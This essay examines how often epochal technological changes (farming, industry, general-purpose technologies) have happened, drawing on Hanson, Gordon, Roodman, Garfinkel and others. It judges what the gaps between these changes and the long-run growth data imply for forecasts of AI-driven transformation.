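# How Often Epochal Technological Change Happens, and What the Gaps Imply for Forecasting AI

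## What counts as an epochal technological change

An epochal technological change is one large enough to alter how most people live or how fast the whole economy grows. The spread of farming and the industrial revolution are the usual examples, and many writers add the arrival of electricity, engines and piped water in the decades around 1900. Economic historians study these changes to explain how some societies became rich. More recently, forecasters have looked at the gaps between them, because a typical gap, if there is one, may help in judging how soon artificial intelligence (AI) could bring the next change.

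Writers who agree on most of the history disagree widely about how many epochal technological changes it contains. The economist Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, calls the American economic revolution of 1870 to 1970 "unique in human history". The essayist deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, concludes from Gordon's work that technology has transformed civilisation once, and he sees no sign that AI is doing it again. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, finds two great accelerations since people lived by hunting, farming and then industry, and the blogger Alexander uses the same count in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, counts three industrial revolutions. Carlota Perez, an economist of innovation, counts five technological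 revolutions since 1771. There are enough rival counts that Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, surveyed which revolutions belong and how many there are. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar (2005), in *Economic Transformations*, list 24 technologies, from the domestication of plants to biotechnology.

| Count | Events | Typical gap between starts | Who uses it |
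|---|---|---|---|
| One | The century from about 1870 to 1970 | None: a single event has no gap, only the half-century or so since it ended | deBoer, drawing on Gordon |
| Two | Farming, industry | One gap, of 6,000 to 7,000 years | Hanson; Alexander |
| Three | Steam, electricity, computing and communications | About a century | Kishtainy |
| Five | Revolutions beginning in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971 | 33 to 63 years, 50 on average | Perez |
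| About two dozen | General-purpose technologies, from farming to biotechnology | About 400 years over ten millennia, but about 20 since the late 1700s | Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar |

These writers mostly accept each other's facts. Hanson agrees that electricity mattered, but he holds that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. In his view, the rest either made little difference or were changes that the prevailing kind of growth would have produced anyway. Perez sets a lower threshold for including a change. The number of changes counted depends on this threshold, and so does the gap between them.

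### Three sizes of change

The smallest change considered here is the arrival of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, identify such technologies by six characteristics. A general-purpose technology develops alongside a cluster of supporting technologies. It makes new technologies possible, and some of these change economic, social or political life. It has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude.

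Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave faster growth out of the six tests for a general-purpose technology, so that a technology's effect on the economy is not settled by definition. Their example is the laser, which meets all six tests. Shops, hospitals and observatories depend on lasers, yet lasers fit into the existing economy without upheaval. Many general-purpose technologies may therefore not be epochal in any sense that an AI forecaster has in mind.

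The six characteristics also come in degrees, so the length of the list depends on how strictly they are applied. Some scholars admit only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, while Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 paper launched the idea, saw a handful in every period. The economic historian Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships and the printing press made the list of 24 when the screw, the pulley and the lever did not. The question is fair, and the average gap between technologies depends on which ones are counted.

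A century of unusually fast improvement in living standards is a larger thing, and here growth rates come in. They are easiest to grasp as doubling times. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain and its harvest grows by 2 percent a year. It brings in 102 sacks the next year, just over 104 the year after, and 200 after 35 years. At 0.1 percent a year the same village needs almost 700 years to reach 200. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the answer closely enough for low rates.)

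Gordon reports that American output per hour of work grew by 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, by 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970, and by 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. At those rates, output per hour doubles in about 47, 25 and 43 years. He subtracts the contributions of better education and more capital per hour to estimate how much of this growth came from technology. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, which economists commonly treat as a proxy for innovation. It was almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two. Gordon thinks even this understates the change, because output statistics omit much of what mattered most to households. They do not count, for example, the rise in life expectancy at birth from about 45 years in 1870 to about 72 in 1970.

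The largest technological changes are changes of growth mode. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. Hanson estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years and the world economy around 2000 about every 15, which is sixty times faster. In Gordon's best half-century, the doubling time of American output per hour fell by slightly less than half. The comparison is loose because total world output and output per hour are different quantities, but refining it would not make the two changes the same size.

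The count of one and the count of two rest on different measures as well as different thresholds, so the three sizes of change do not lie on a single scale. Farming allowed the world to support far more people, but for most of its history those people lived close to subsistence. A writer who looks for better living standards will therefore barely notice farming, which Hanson ranks alongside industry. Gordon sees virtually no economic growth for millennia before 1770. Hanson's method does not separate out the century after 1870, which falls inside one long and gradual transition to industrial growth.

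The statistician Nate Silver has tried to place every invention on one scale, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver says that, as with earthquakes, each level is about ten times rarer than the one below it. Level 7 includes credit cards and other leading inventions of a decade. Level 8 includes candidates for technology of the century, such as electricity, the car and the internet. Level 9 includes agriculture, the wheel and the printing press, and level 10 is for a technology that opens a new epoch for the planet.

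Bigger changes are surely rarer, but the factor of ten is an analogy, and Silver's own examples fit it badly. His three candidates for technology of the century all arrived within about 150 years, and he puts both printing and nuclear weapons at level 9, though they are only five centuries apart. These examples are too few to refute the rule, but it isn't reliable enough to use in calculations.

### Claims about AI differ in the same way

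*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) noted that researchers were using "transformative AI" for events of very different size. One definition required a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another required only radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and a third covered anything between a system for one narrow task and superintelligence.

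Their remedy begins with a minimum condition. A change is transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how far they move things). This gives three grades:

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
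- Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI could shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being as far as the farming and industrial revolutions shifted them.

The middle grade corresponds to a general-purpose technology and the top grade roughly to a change of growth mode. Gordon's special century has no grade of its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" for the whole shift to self-sustaining growth, so the gains of 1870 to 1970 count towards it, and deBoer's single event is a late part of Hanson's second. This usage resolves much of the apparent conflict between Gordon and their judgement that electricity and the engine, taken alone, did not change measures of well-being as much as the industrial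 revolution did.

They add that no single invention has clearly produced a change of the top grade. Those changes came from clusters of technologies combined with other changes in society. AI might still qualify, since it is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology. But the historical rate for single inventions is the wrong one for estimating how often top-grade changes happen.

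The forecast chance that AI will bring major change depends heavily on how large a change is meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts on Silver's scale from April and May 2026. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank at level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Added up, these give a 70 percent chance of something at least as big as electricity, 35 percent for something at least as big as agriculture, and 11 percent for a new epoch. A journalist could report any of these three totals as the chance that AI "transforms the world", and a sceptic could reject the 11 percent figure while accepting the 70 percent one.

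### From a count to a probability

Three forecasting terms connect the historical counts to such figures. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with the present one. The base rate is how often the event has occurred in that class. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence specific to it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky illustrates a prior with a founder who announces that a new company will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none become anything like Google, so the prior is tiny and the founder needs very good evidence to overcome it.

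The reference class is fairly obvious for start-ups, but for epochal changes most of the argument is about which events to include. Perez's five revolutions have come roughly once every 50 years. If such events arrive independently at that rate, the chance of a new one beginning in any given 25 years is about two in five. Farming and industry were about 7,000 years apart, and the same calculation with that gap gives a chance of less than half of one percent. Both estimates are crude because they assume that the passing of calendar years creates opportunities for change, which Alexander rejects. The lower estimate also rests on a single gap. Still, the two differ about a hundredfold before any evidence about AI is considered.

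### Invention, adoption and effect

Two people who agree on how large a change must be and which events qualify can still measure different gaps between events, because a large technological change has no single date. Someone first invents the technology, or a workable version of it. Most firms or households adopt it later, often much later, and its effects appear in statistics on output or health later still.

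Electricity is hard to date. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book emphasized the practical dynamo of 1867, but Bekar and colleagues have since moved away from any single date because electric power also needed transformers, transmission lines and much else. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau date the electrical era from 1894 to 1930. Gordon places his "Great Inventions", electricity chief among them, in the late nineteenth century but finds the fastest productivity growth between 1920 and 1970. The computer is also hard to date. Bekar and colleagues are confident that it was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and that it was one by 1990, but they think when it became one is debatable.

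Steam took even longer to bring gains. Accounts of technological revolutions commonly start the age of steam around 1770, but Kishtainy reports that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found its gains came only after 1830. Crafts attributed the delay to the small share of the economy made up by the industries that first used steam.

The gap between steam and electricity can look short or long if the dates compared mark different stages of each technology. The practical dynamo came 97 years after the start of the steam age, and Gordon's fast half-century of productivity growth began 90 years after steam's measurable gains. Comparing like stages therefore gives similar gaps. Carelessly mixing stages gives 37 years, from steam's gains to the dynamo, or 150, from the start of the steam age to Gordon's half-century.

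The older and larger events are harder to date. Alexander concedes that the farming and industrial revolutions were long processes, and suggests dating each by either its start or its peak. Hanson fits the data in two ways, which give 1903 and 2020 as the year the industrial mode became dominant. deBoer counts only one event, and he has changed its starting date. His earlier essay, *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, started the great period around 1830, forty years before the date he now prefers.

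Mixing dates of invention with dates of effect is most misleading in arguments about the present. DeBoer is dating by effect when he says that he will believe in an AI transformation once economic growth departs from its usual 2 percent or so. People who announce that the transformation has begun are usually dating by invention. Steam and electricity both existed for decades while barely affecting national statistics, so weak growth today is poor evidence that nothing large has started. It is also no evidence that something large has started, because most inventions that have not yet affected growth never will.

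Once a writer has decided how large a change must be to count as epochal and which stage of it to date, two questions remain. The first is whether the gaps between changes are real or result from sparse data, chance and the choice of landmarks. The second is what probability of a new epochal change the gaps imply if they are real.

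## What two million years of growth estimates show

Hanson's two accelerations, farming and industry, come from estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Economic historians can estimate this fairly directly only for the last century or two. They derive earlier figures from other estimates, and almost all of the supposed quiet stretch between farming and industry falls in that earlier period.

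### Estimating output in 10,000 BC

Long-run estimates of world output multiply population by income per person. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts its series in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, at 1990 prices, which makes a world product of $1.6 billion. The series reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. The $400 is economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so nearly all growth in output before then came from population growth.

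Scholars base their estimates of ancient populations on the few surviving censuses, such as Rome's and China's, and on the number of people that a given kind of farming can feed. Most of them use figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their early numbers by saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Evidence is even scarcer for the period before 10,000 BC. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 paper shaped most later work, took three figures from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey: 125,000 people in one million BC, a million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC.

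In 1998 the economic historian Brad De Long turned Kremer's population series into an output series. He had noticed that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, income per person was higher when population was growing faster, and he applied that relation to the previous million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that the relation comes from the very period when people were escaping subsistence. As a rough check, Maddison's later estimates put income per person at $467 in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, whereas De Long's method gives a large rise in the first thousand years and a small one in the next five hundred.

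Hanson kept most of De Long's series but replaced Deevey's figures with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people in about 750,000 BC. That estimate is probably a mistake. Roodman checked its source, a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and found that the area and density Weiss gives multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The larger number may be no better, but if it were right, population would have more than halved by 10,000 BC, and Hanson's long era of steady growth among hunters, which rests on a couple of data points, would disappear.

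One widely used population database lists a possible error of 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Published estimates differ by much less, rarely more than 30 percent. But researchers have copied and adjusted each other's figures for decades, so the agreement is weak evidence that any of the estimates is right.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted this history with a few curves, each growing at a constant rate. He revised the paper several times, and the numbers in the table come from the May 2000 version, which uses 54 data points.

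Hanson's simpler fit adds the curves together. If a large hunting economy grows very slowly beside a tiny farming economy that grows faster, total output follows hunting for a long time, until farming overtakes it and the total grows at farming's rate. The sum needs four terms to fit well, and Hanson could not identify one of them. That term doubles every 58 years and seems to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a sum allows.

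Hanson therefore preferred a second formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution. If x is the size of the old mode and y the size of the new one, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The number a controls how early the new mode affects the total. If the new mode is a hundredth the size of the old, a plain sum, where a is 1, gives it about 1 percent of the weight in the overall growth rate. With the value Hanson found for farming's arrival, 2.4, it gets practically none, so the change comes late and suddenly. With his value for industry, 0.094, it gets 39 percent, and the change takes centuries.

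| Fit (May 2000 version) | Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four curves | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 |
| Constant elasticity | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
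| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

In the preferred fit, 6.3 years is the doubling time the world economy should reach once industry has taken over. In that fit, the takeover was still incomplete around 2000, when the economy was doubling about every 15 years.

Both fits have average errors of under 2 percent by Hanson's measure, compared with 10 percent for a single accelerating curve. The smaller errors are less impressive than they look, because each of his fits has eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has about three. The number of modes also depends on the formula, since a sum needs four curves and the other formula needs three.

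Hanson bases his forecast on two regularities in the preferred fit. Hunting and farming each multiplied world output by a few hundred before a faster mode took over (about 480 for hunting, or 8.9 doublings, and 190 for farming, or 7.6 doublings). Each new mode also doubled 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. For reference, Hanson adds a fourth case, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years for some 550 million years. If the next mode is faster by one of these past ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

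He tried two rules for estimating when the next growth mode would arrive. Under the first, it arrives when industry has multiplied world output by the same factor as an earlier mode did. This gives 1976 based on farming and 1996 based on hunting, both already past when he published them, and 2072 based on brain growth. The second rule starts counting only when industry becomes dominant, in 2020. If industry then doubles output 7.6 times, as farming did, at 6.3 years per doubling, it takes about 48 years, which gives 2067. Using the doublings of hunting gives 2075, and using those of brain size gives 2120. The four-curve sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, with the next mode's doubling time between about 18 days and four years.

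The dates of 1976 and 1996 should count against the forecast more than they usually do. The one rule Hanson could check against events failed, and he then offered another that nobody would be able to check for decades.

In one test that the models could have failed, Hanson fitted them only to data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for 2000 with actual output. The four-curve sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred fit predicted 22-fold growth, mostly because it put industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020, but it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates, which limits their use for forecasting when the next change will come.

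Hanson's forecasts changed from version to version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) predicted a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In May 2000 he thought the change was likely within a century, with a doubling time of weeks. By December 2000 he had shortened the doubling time to days, but he wrote that history suggested this only "weakly", which seems about right.

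Hanson also looks for support in archaeology in his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*. He concedes that the data on early eras are poor, and predicts from his model that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that fit this prediction, such as stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles much later ones. But we would also expect a gradual record if there had never been separate growth modes.

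### Extrapolating from the dates alone

A cruder calculation uses only dates and ignores output. Hanson's hunting mode begins in 2,000,000 BC and farming becomes dominant in 4856 BC, a gap of about 1,995,000 years. If industry began in 1800, the next gap was about 6,660 years, or one three-hundredth as long. If the gap after that shrank by the same ratio, it would last 22 years, and the next epochal change should have come in 1822.

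With industry dated to 2020, as in Hanson's preferred fit, the second gap is about 6,880 years and the ratio is 290. The next gap is then 24 years, which puts the next change in 2044. The same arithmetic produces both 2044, which seems like a forecast about AI, and 1822, which seems like a mistake, because it always puts the next change a couple of decades after the date chosen for industry.

The forecast also depends on the starting date. The calculation starts in 2,000,000 BC only because Hanson's data begin there. De Long's series begins in 1,000,000 BC, and starting there moves the next change from 2044 to about 2067. If the calculation continues past 2044, the next gap lasts a month and the one after it two and a half hours.

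Three dates give only one ratio between gaps, so testing whether the ratio is constant takes a fourth date. Hanson's brain-growth mode supplies one, 550 million BC, and the ratio between its gap and the next is about 275, close to the 290 for the later pair of gaps. But the match depends on starting human history in two million BC. Starting it in one million BC gives ratios of about 550 and 145. With so few points and so much freedom in dating them, a good match is easy to find and is only weak evidence that the ratio is constant.

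### One accelerating curve

The rival reading is that growth followed a single curve, with no separate modes and no gaps between them. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The year came from the fit. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that the day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. In 2023 the world's population was a little over eight billion.

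Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises with size steeply enough for the curve to reach infinity at a finite date. In the usual equation, the growth rate equals a constant times the size of the population or economy raised to a power B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the population doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. A population that doubles in 100 years then doubles again in 50, then in 25, and so on, so the curve reaches infinity after 200 years.

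Any B above zero leads to infinity in a finite time, equal to 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 3 percent growth a year, that is about 33 years if B is 1 and 61 if B is 0.55. Growth can also outrun any exponential without reaching infinity at any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of size.

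Kremer gave the curve an economic rationale in 1993, arguing that more people have more ideas and that better technology feeds more people. He regressed population growth on population over a million years, and his estimates of B included 1.03 and 1.22. On this view, farming and industry are parts of one long acceleration, and early history looks uneventful because the population was small and therefore grew slowly.

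Roodman added random shocks to the equation. They hit the economy at every moment and feed into all later growth, so a plague or an early invention can shift the course of history. When he ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC many times, some simulated economies took off before 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date at which his model projects infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

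Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will start to matter, such as natural resources or the time that inventions take to spread. Output might still grow enormously before such limits stopped it, and he thinks AI is the most likely cause of that growth. Output might instead collapse. When he added a stock of natural resources that growth uses up, output in his simulation rose sharply and then fell to nothing.

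Roodman also tested the model by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data, simulating thousands of futures, and checking where actual output fell among them. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations that started from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 also landed above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier surge. If the model were right, the chance of three given dates in a row all landing that high would be about one in a thousand. Roodman takes this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

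The single curve also does badly on early history. When fitted to the full million years, the model gives a 98 percent chance that the human economy never takes off. Roodman suspects that one set of parameters cannot describe life both before and after language, which is partly why he prefers to start the data in 10,000 BC.

The date of 2047 is also less stable than the 16-year margin suggests. When Roodman stopped the same series in 2000, the median date for infinity was 2031, so nineteen more years of data pushed it back by sixteen years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated De Long's data in a similar way. Growth in the years 0 to 500 gave an infinity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gave one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gave one in the late twentieth century. Several dates projected this way have already passed, so these extrapolations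 are a poor guide to timing, even if they are informative about direction.

### Was growth episodic?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested whether growth was hyperbolic from the start of farming to the twentieth century and found almost no evidence that it was. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. His Kremer-style regression on population up to 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. He agreed that growth accelerated in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but argued that a single break at that time explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic trend lasting ten thousand years.

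Garfinkel also argued from history that farming societies differed from industrial ones in almost every way that might affect growth. In farming societies, energy came from plants and muscle, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, and organised research barely existed. Modern countries have gone from stagnation to rapid growth after removing some obstacle, such as bad government, and perhaps the whole world did something similar. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas contributed a good deal to the population surge after 1500, and that this one-off gain is weak evidence about any underlying trend.

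In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, and his arithmetic shows how much the case for a speed-up depends on them. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low by half and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning implies a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is quite believable, and the evidence for a speed-up disappears.

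Christiano did not think this favoured separate modes. Throwing out the bad data removes one point in favour of continuous acceleration, but also one of the main points against it. That leaves clear acceleration since 1500, where the data are best, and a very long-run increase that nobody disputes. He also objected that a model with several modes has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is false. When he simulated continuous growth with random shocks, the results often looked like two different curves joined together, and a historian would probably have called the join a revolution.

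That last point bears on Garfinkel's newest evidence, radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists use the number of dated remains from a period as a rough measure of how many people lived then, and in several regions the counts show a burst of growth within a particular millennium. Researchers tend to attribute these bursts to the start of intensive farming. Christiano pointed out that many of these regions had farmed for a long time before the burst, and he suspected that researchers had used the burst itself to date the start of "intensive" farming. Garfinkel conceded that this might be so.

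Roodman thought Garfinkel had focused on the wrong number. Kremer found a B of about 1, but any B above zero is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 is well below Kremer's value but only just excludes Roodman's 0.55. Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in the debate had specified how far, and in what pattern, the data should deviate from each theory, which is necessary to judge which theory fits better. He was still open to the idea that growth had come in episodes, as his own results for the nineteenth century suggested.

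Yakovenko's retest of von Foerster's curve, with population data up to 2023, also points to a break. He finds roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, slow acceleration until about 1700, and then an abrupt switch to a much steeper curve that would reach infinity in 2030. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. But his early figures come from the same database whose compilers allow for errors of 75 to 100 percent. Roodman avoids it because so many of its values are interpolations between other people's estimates, which may also be why the early curve looks smooth.

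The evidence before about 1500 is too poor to settle whether growth came in separate modes or followed a hyperbola, and better statistics will not fix that. A forecast based on a stable gap of 7,000 years between epochal changes depends on the same weak numbers as one based on a hyperbola. The choice between them matters less in practice, though, because Hanson's separate modes also lead to a forecast of explosive growth within about a century, as both Roodman and Karnofsky have noted. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* says that his case for taking such growth seriously would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of modes, but would mostly stand. A third reading, in which the industrial revolution was a single break with no pattern behind it, would undercut his case, and long-run growth data cannot rule it out.

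### When growth began in England

Estimates for single countries with good records are more reliable. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for so long a period. The method relies on the fact that farmland was limited, so when technology didn't change, wages fell as the number of workers grew and rose as it shrank.

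The Black Death and later plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could hardly have happened if productivity had improved in between. But during the seventeenth century, England began to support more people at higher wages than before.

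Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Those rates are slow by modern standards, with doubling times of roughly 350 and 140 years. They attribute much of the faster output growth of the industrial revolution to the declining importance of land, rather than to productivity growth, after steam power made it possible to produce energy without relying on land.

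Other scholars date the start of growth differently. The traditional date is around 1800. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in British income per person from 1270 onwards, while Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues differ from Clark largely because of their method. They take their main wage series from him but analyse it together with population, whereas he averaged changes in wages, rents and other factor prices. Clark remarked that the swings in his productivity series are inexplicable unless they are measurement error. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates cover only England, and the margin of error around their estimate of zero growth includes the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500.

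Their result fits a break better than a smooth curve, because continuous acceleration in a leading economy would not produce three and a half centuries without growth followed by steady growth. But it puts the start of the break two centuries before steam had a measurable effect. The estimated start of industry is now 1600, 1730, 1800, 1903 or 2020, depending on the author and method, so the length of any gap measured from "the industrial revolution" depends on which date is used.

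### The slowdown since 1960

Growth has not kept accelerating in the period with the best data. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. World output has held up better because countries such as China have been catching up, but in Roodman's tests it has fallen further and further below the model's central prediction since 1960. Income per person in the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for most of its history, has grown by an average of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no sign of the acceleration a hyperbola requires.

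Defenders of the hyperbola can explain part of this. In Kremer's account, growth speeds up because extra output leads to extra people, who have extra ideas, and output stopped having this effect on population when richer families began having fewer children. The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the fact, and it means the old curve no longer applies unless something other than population turns extra output into extra ideas.

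Hanson's preferred fit has the same problem. Its formula makes overall growth a weighted average of the farming and industrial rates. The weights are equal in 2020, which implies that the world economy was growing at about 5.5 percent a year by then. From 2000 to 2019, the formula multiplies world output by about 2.7, but output only doubled in Roodman's series. Hanson's data, unlike Roodman's, include an allowance for better products, but spreading that allowance evenly over time raises Roodman's figure only to about 2.3.

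Roodman thinks it is impossible to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so, and he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The slowdown has lasted sixty years, which is short compared with the 7,000 years between farming and industry, but the economy now doubles every 15 to 20 years. It has therefore doubled three or four times during the slowdown, as many times as the farming economy did in about 3,000 years. Anyone who measures history in doublings, so that the long quiet stretches count for little, must also treat the recent slowdown as long.

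## Dated lists of great inventions and milestones

Because estimates of world output before 1500 are so poor, many writers instead list the great inventions, date each one and measure the time between them. Archaeologists can often date early wheels or writing better than anyone can estimate world output at the time. But the gaps depend heavily on which events the writer chooses to list.

### The 24 general-purpose technologies

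Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 list of 24 technologies is one of the more careful attempts, because every entry had to meet set criteria, such as wide use and much room for improvement. The list starts with farming, so it leaves out speech, clothing and fire, although everything on it relies on them.

| Period | Technologies | Number | Average years per technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000 to 1000 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 | 1,100 |
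| 1000 BC to 1700 | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 3 | 900 |
| 1700 to 1900 | Steam engine, factory, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 | 33 |
| 1900 to 2000 | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 | 14 |
| After 2000 | Nanotechnology | 1 | |

Some gaps are much longer than the averages. About 4,000 years separate smelting from the wheel, and close to 2,000 separate iron from the water wheel. But the Romans had water wheels, so the second gap exists only because the list dates them to their wide use in the early Middle Ages.

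Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses these counts to argue that waves of technology are accelerating. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *The Coming Wave*, he counts seven technologies in the 10,000 years before 1000 BC, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. A review from Air University reports that he believes a 25th is in progress.

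The list is inconsistent because its later entries are narrower than its early ones. Railways and iron steamships are uses of the steam engine, and cars and aeroplanes are uses of the internal combustion engine. The internet runs on computers. Mass production and lean production are later ways of organising a factory. The list doesn't divide its ancient entries this finely. "Iron", for example, covers ploughs, swords and nails.

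If we merge the later entries into their parent technologies, four remain between 1700 and 1900 and two in the twentieth century. That is one every 50 years in both periods, so the list no longer shows acceleration since 1700. The pace after 1700 is still much faster than before, when the ten entries came about 1,100 years apart. Merging the ancient entries in the same way, with bronze and iron counted under smelting and the two domestications as one, makes the difference larger.

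Bekar and colleagues keep the list long because they want to study how several general-purpose technologies interact and replace one another, and a strict definition usually leaves at most one per economic epoch. They also offer a narrower definition for anyone who wants only technologies with many distinct uses, which would exclude printing, sailing ships, railways, cars and aeroplanes. Both definitions suit their purpose, but Bekar and colleagues did not design either one to measure the gaps between technologies.

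Other changes to the list would also weaken the acceleration. Mokyr thought the screw, the pulley and the lever, all ancient, had as good a claim as some of the entries, and he doubted whether the factory was a technique at all. The newest entries also met a lower standard than steam and iron, which had already proved themselves, because a book published in 2005 could include nanotechnology only for what it was expected to do. Such expectations are not always met. Bekar and colleagues note that hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but had never become efficient enough to spread.

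The gaps between milestones may not shrink at all in modern times if each milestone has to mark a change of the same size. DeLong estimates in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* that roughly a fifth of the economy has been transformed every thirty years since 1870. That rate is steady over the same period in which the milestones in the list of 24 seem to come faster.

### From the first stars to the internet

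Some more ambitious lists cover the whole history of life. Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva, published 27 milestones in 2002 and 2003. They start with the first stars, 10 billion years ago, and end with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted them in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that progress is accelerating towards a transformation around 2045. By then, Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, had compiled 20 milestones of his own, from the origin of life to the collapse of communism in 1991.

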